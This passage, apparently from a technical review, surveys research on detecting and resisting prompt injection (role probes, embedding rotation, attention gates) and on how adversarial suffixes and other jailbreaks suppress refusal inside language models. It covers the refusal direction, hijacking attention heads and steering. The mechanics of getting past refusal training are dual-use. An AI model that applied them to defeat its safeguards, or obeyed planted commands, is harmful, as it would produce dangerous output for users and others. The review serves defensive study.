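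The researchers therefore compared each attack with the same moment in the same task without the injection. Across six models, the median AUROC of standard probes fell from 0.99 to 0.87, and the probes raised false alarms on 80% of the moments without an injection. The probes also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an injection. Adding both kinds of harmless example to the training data cut the false alarm rates to 17% and 11%, respectively. In applications not included in the training data, false alarms stayed low, but the retrained probes flagged only 58% of injections without special formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probes.

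Edelman and colleagues detect injections with a role probe that they train without any examples of injections. The application knows the true role of every message, so they raise an alarm when the probe reads part of a tool's output as having a different role. The probe worked best when they trained it on conversations made of random tokens, which contain no attacks, so it couldn't learn their position or format. It separated clean conversations from successful imitations almost perfectly, and did better than probes trained on real injections when false alarms had to stay below 1%. It can't detect a planted command that the model follows without mistaking its source.

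### Marking the role in every token

A detector leaves the model as vulnerable as before. One way to change the model itself is to mark each token's role in its initial vector, as ASIDE does. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a learned vector for each role:

input vector = token vector + role vector

The model learns the role vectors during instruction tuning, together with its other weights. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extends the design with a second set of learned role vectors for a later component.

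The rotation in ASIDE, by Zverev and colleagues, divides the coordinates into pairs and turns each pair (*x*, *y*) into (−*y*, *x*). If a word's first two coordinates are (3, 1) in an instruction, they are (−1, 3) in a web page. The dot product of these two pairs is −3 + 3 = 0. It is 0 for every other pair too, so the two versions of a word are perpendicular and have the same length.

Zverev and colleagues trained several models with each design on ordinary instructions, without examples of attacks. Compared with standard models, the rotation lowered the average success rate of planted commands from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, from 15.3% to 8.8% on a version with code, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another benchmark. The learned role vectors lowered these rates by at most 2 percentage points. This may be because training without attacks gives the model little reason to learn a useful role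 vector, whereas the rotation is there from the start.

The rotation may reduce performance more in larger systems. When Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied it to gpt-oss-20b in *Heads of Security*, the model largely lost the ability to call tools. It completed at most 10% of the tasks on one agent benchmark and almost none on three others, even though the researchers tried several adaptations of the method.

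### Gates on attention

Shilov and colleagues propose a smaller change, which acts on the attention heads. The application labels every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat format. Each head then learns how much to reduce its attention from one kind of token to another:

new score = old score + ln σ(*g*)

Here *g* is a trained number, and σ converts it into a gate between 0 and 1. The gate multiplies the attention weight, just as InstABoost multiplies it by a constant. The table shows a head that at first attends mostly to a planted command.

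| Text | Original weight | Gate | After multiplying | After dividing by the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Planted command | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Chat format | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.45 | 1.00 |

With three kinds of token, each head has nine gates. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so the method trains 80 × 64 × 9 = 46,080 numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each training example pairs a user's instruction with a planted one, and training rewards the response that follows the user's instruction.

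To test the gates, Shilov and colleagues trained another language model to write planted commands by trial and error. The best attacker succeeded against the undefended gpt-oss-20b in 97% of cases. The best rate fell to 85% against SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model on the same kind of examples, and to 10% against the gates. For Llama-3.3-70B, the three rates were 99%, 82% and 1%. The attacker trained against the gated gpt-oss-20b succeeded so rarely during training that it had little to learn from, which may make the gates look somewhat stronger than they are. Attackers with full access to the weights could still reach a 50% success rate, but they needed about three times as much computation as against the undefended model.

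The gates did little damage to other abilities. On a difficult knowledge test with five worked examples in the prompt, gpt-oss-20b scored 68.3% without a defence, 67.2% with the gates, 59.4% with SecAlign and 52.1% with the rotation.

Most heads learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority learned to attend to it more. Shilov and colleagues tested the two groups separately by asking gpt-oss-20b to summarise emails and report any planted commands. The original model reported 11.0% of them. With only the gates that increase attention to untrusted text, it reported 28.2%, which suggests that those heads help it recognise an attack. With all the gates on, it obeyed fewer commands but reported only 3.1%, so the full defence also makes the model less likely to warn the user about an injection.

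Shilov and colleagues also trained role probes on the gated model, using Ye and colleagues' method. Tool output registered as tool output much more often, and the planted commands registered less as user text. Changing only the attention also reduced the role confusion, which links the two accounts. The result doesn't show whether the model resists the commands because the confusion is lower or because it attends less to them.

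The gates depend on the application to decide which text to trust. They work best when the untrusted text is purely data, but an agent that installs software may have to follow instructions from a web page. With no attack present, the gates reduced the share of tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed from 33.7% to 18.3% on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which outside text can contain helpful instructions. In all these tests, the system prompt and the user's messages had the same trusted label, so the gates don't protect against hostile text from the user.

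## Adversarial strings that suppress refusal: what happens inside the model

A chat model that refuses a harmful request will sometimes comply if the user adds a certain string of meaningless characters after it, even though the wording of the request is unchanged. A command planted in a web page can work because the model misidentifies who wrote it, but these strings contain no readable command and no claim about who wrote them.

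The refusal here comes from safety training, not a system prompt, so these strings can't show how a model ranks a system prompt against a user's message. They do show how a behaviour can fail when it depends on the model reading one stretch of text just before it answers. Following a system prompt's rules depends on the same kind of reading. Zheng and colleagues also found that safety prompts push the activation at the last input token towards refusal, and the strings act at the same position.

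### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in the residual stream that makes a model refuse. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the chat-format tokens that follow the instruction. For each of these tokens and each layer, they computed

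*r* = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

This gave many candidates. They kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate examples while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

Erasing the chosen direction from the residual stream largely stopped 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from refusing harmful requests. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless requests. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga might be dangerous.

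Together these tests are strong evidence that the direction controls refusal, but its name describes only its effect on the model's behavior. Harmful and harmless instructions differ in content as well as in how the model responds, so the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge.

### Eight heads that stop reading the request

Arditi and colleagues tested how one adversarial string affects the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refuses, each alone, with the adversarial string, and with a random string of the same length. At the last input token, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction both for the instructions alone and with random strings. With the adversarial string, they looked much like the activations for harmless instructions.

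The researchers then measured each attention head's output along the refusal direction and picked the eight heads with the largest output on harmful requests. These heads normally attend to the request, but when the adversarial string was present, their attention moved to the string and their output along the refusal direction fell sharply. Random strings did not have this effect.

Suppose one of these heads would add 4 units of refusal if all its attention went to the request, and none if it all went to the string. With a weight of 0.7 on the request, the head adds 2.8 units. If the string draws attention away and reduces that weight to 0.1, the head adds 0.4. The attention mask keeps the activations at the request's own tokens the same in both cases, so whatever the model computed there about the request is still available, but little of it enters the head's output.

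Text can therefore lose its effect on a model while it is still in the input. If it affects the output through only a few attention heads, it has to compete with other text for their attention. This competition can gradually weaken a system prompt over a long conversation, whereas an adversarial string takes effect within one message. If a system prompt rule depended on a similarly small group of heads, it could lose its effect in the same way, although Arditi and colleagues did not test such a rule.

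They traced only one string in one small model. They observed the heads' attention but did not move it back to the request to check whether the refusal returned.

### Measuring how far a string takes over

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B and 1,200 adversarial strings. In 1,000 successful attacks, they prevented particular groups of later tokens from attending to the string. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked attention to the string from only the chat-format tokens just before the answer. Nearly all still failed when the researchers also forced the answer to begin with "Sure", so the string does more than produce an agreeable first word.

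In the reverse experiment, they paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same requests, then copied the attention outputs at those few format tokens from each successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. The route from the string to the format tokens is therefore necessary in nearly all cases and sufficient in most.

To measure how much a stretch of text *T* contributes at the last token before the answer, they defined a dominance score for each layer:

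dominance of *T* = (*y*<sub>T</sub> · *y*) / ‖*y*‖²

Here *y* is the attention layer's whole output at that token, and *y*<sub>T</sub> is the part that comes from *T*. If the request contributes (0, 1) and the string (3, 0), then *y* is (3, 1) and ‖*y*‖² is 10. The string's dominance score is 0.9 and the request's is 0.1. The scores of all the texts add up to 1. Unlike attention weights, the score depends on the value vectors.

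The adversarial strings contributed more to the attention output than other additions to the same requests, including random words, historical facts, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks. Their contribution was more than 1.5 times as large when averaged over the upper half of the layers, and in some layers the string supplied nearly all of the attention output. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

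Some strings work on many more requests than others. Most succeeded on over 2% of 741 harmful requests, and the strongest on 20% to 60%. Across 350 strings, average dominance at layer 20 had a rank correlation of 0.55 with a string's success rate. The correlation persisted when the researchers counted only the string-request pairs that the model had refused, so successful attacks alone don't explain it. Much of the variation in success remains unexplained, and dominance doesn't show what the string's contribution pushes the model to do.

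In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) studied several kinds of jailbreak in Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B. For each attention head, they measured how much the original request and the text added by the attack each contributed to the head's output along the refusal direction. The added text pushed against refusal in about 20 heads per model, mostly in the first four layers, and towards refusal in a similar number, mostly in later layers. So the added text may suppress refusal directly, as well as drawing attention away from the request.

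Suppressing eight heads of the first group directly, without any attack text, made Llama-3-8B comply with 95% of harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Suppressing 21 random heads made it comply with only 4%. This shows that losing a few heads is enough to disable refusal, though real attacks may not all work this way. The heads also came from a small sample, because of about 10,000 attack attempts, only 176 against Llama-3-8B turned a refusal into compliance.

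### Damping the strongest contributions

If hijacking depends on a few very strong contributions, weakening those should restore the refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked all the contributions from the user's text to the format tokens by attention weight and shrank the top 1% to a tenth of their size. The method requires no training and no knowledge of whether the text contains an adversarial string or where it is.

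The table shows the results for 1,500 attack prompts per model and for two tests of usefulness, MMLU and AlpacaEval, which rates answers to ordinary requests.

| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

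The method probably has few side effects because it changes only what the format tokens attend to. The answer's tokens can attend to the request as usual.

The attack prompts used strings made to attack the undefended models, so the test doesn't show how well the damping would work against strings made to get around it.

### Recognising harm without refusing

The attention mask prevents the string from changing the activations of the request that precedes it. The mask doesn't guarantee that those activations represent the request as harmful, but *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that they often do. When the model had accepted a harmful instruction, the activations at the instruction's last token were closer to those of other harmful instructions, while the activations at the last token of the whole input, after the format tokens, were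 closer to those of accepted instructions.

To check that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless instructions asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, but it generally left the answer at "No". The two signals also diverged under some jailbreaks, which lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high.

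Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar division between harm and refusal features, and found that the harm features help activate the refusal features. For seven kinds of harmful request, they identified the sparse-autoencoder features that most affected refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They treated the features common to all seven as refusal features and the rest as harm features. Reversing the harm features lowered the refusal features' activity at the final format tokens by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for much larger random sets of features.

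They then compared openly harmful requests with versions reworded to look harmless:

| | Gemma, refusal features | Gemma, harm features | Llama, refusal features | Llama, harm features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop when the attack succeeded | 73% | 49% | 40% | 10% |
| Drop when the attack failed | 18% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

The successful attacks mostly affected the refusal features in Llama but weakened both the refusal and harm features in Gemma. These labels may be wrong, because a feature common to seven kinds of harm could represent harm in general rather than refusal. Yeo and colleagues also found that meaningless strings didn't work against their two models, so their suffix experiments used readable phrases, such as ones presenting the request as fiction. These phrases reduced the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama.

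Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *HARC* that attacks differ in which signal they suppress. In Llama-3.1-8B, giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, and disguising the request as code suppressed both. Persuasive rewriting suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal direction active, and the model still complied, so activity along that direction doesn't guarantee a refusal. The harmfulness signal returned during the answer, strongly for the persona and rewriting attacks and more weakly for code, but too late to change the outcome.

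Chua and colleagues left meaningless strings out of this analysis. As a defense, they fine-tuned the model so that harmful requests activate both directions before and during the answer. This cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack to less than a quarter in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Whether one direction is enough

Later work has complicated the claim that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They found cones of directions in which any mixture with positive weights also controls refusal. They also found independent directions, where removing one does not change the model's use of another. Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent, because later layers can mix them.

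Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including replies to requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any one of them to Gemma-2-9B made it refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests. The refusals differed in wording, with one direction producing reminders that the model is not human and another producing short expressions of confusion.

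Differences between the directions would be hard to see when the models refused nearly everything, but weaker steering showed much the same trade-off. Removing directions gave further evidence that they share a common part. Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds together undid 70% to 87% of refusals of harmful requests in three models, while removing most of the separate directions undid far fewer. Arditi and colleagues' single direction may be a good summary of what different refusals share. A string that suppresses this shared part could affect many kinds of refusal at once, though Joad and colleagues did not test any strings.

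### Models that reason before answering

Most of these experiments used small models that answer immediately, whereas many newer models write out their reasoning first. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to track refusal throughout the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped at the last few tokens before the answer. A small set of attention heads caused much of the drop, and silencing 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. The Phi-4 and Qwen3 reasoning models, which had better safety training, showed little or no drop.

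As in the string attacks, the drop occurs at a few fixed tokens just before the answer, but here it occurs even for plain harmful requests. In Arditi and colleagues' trace of those attacks, heads that normally supply the refusal signal stop doing so, whereas here other heads counteract it.

Written reasoning can also support a refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused.

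| Reasoning in the context | Steering during the answer | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Written under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Written under steering | No | 48% |

The original reasoning preserved many refusals despite the steering. Reasoning written under steering reduced refusals, and nearly half of its effect remained after the steering stopped. Later tokens can attend to the reasoning text, so it can carry a decision forward, just as earlier replies in French keep a conversation in French. The experiment changed activations in one model and used no adversarial strings, so it doesn't show whether such strings work less well on models that reason.
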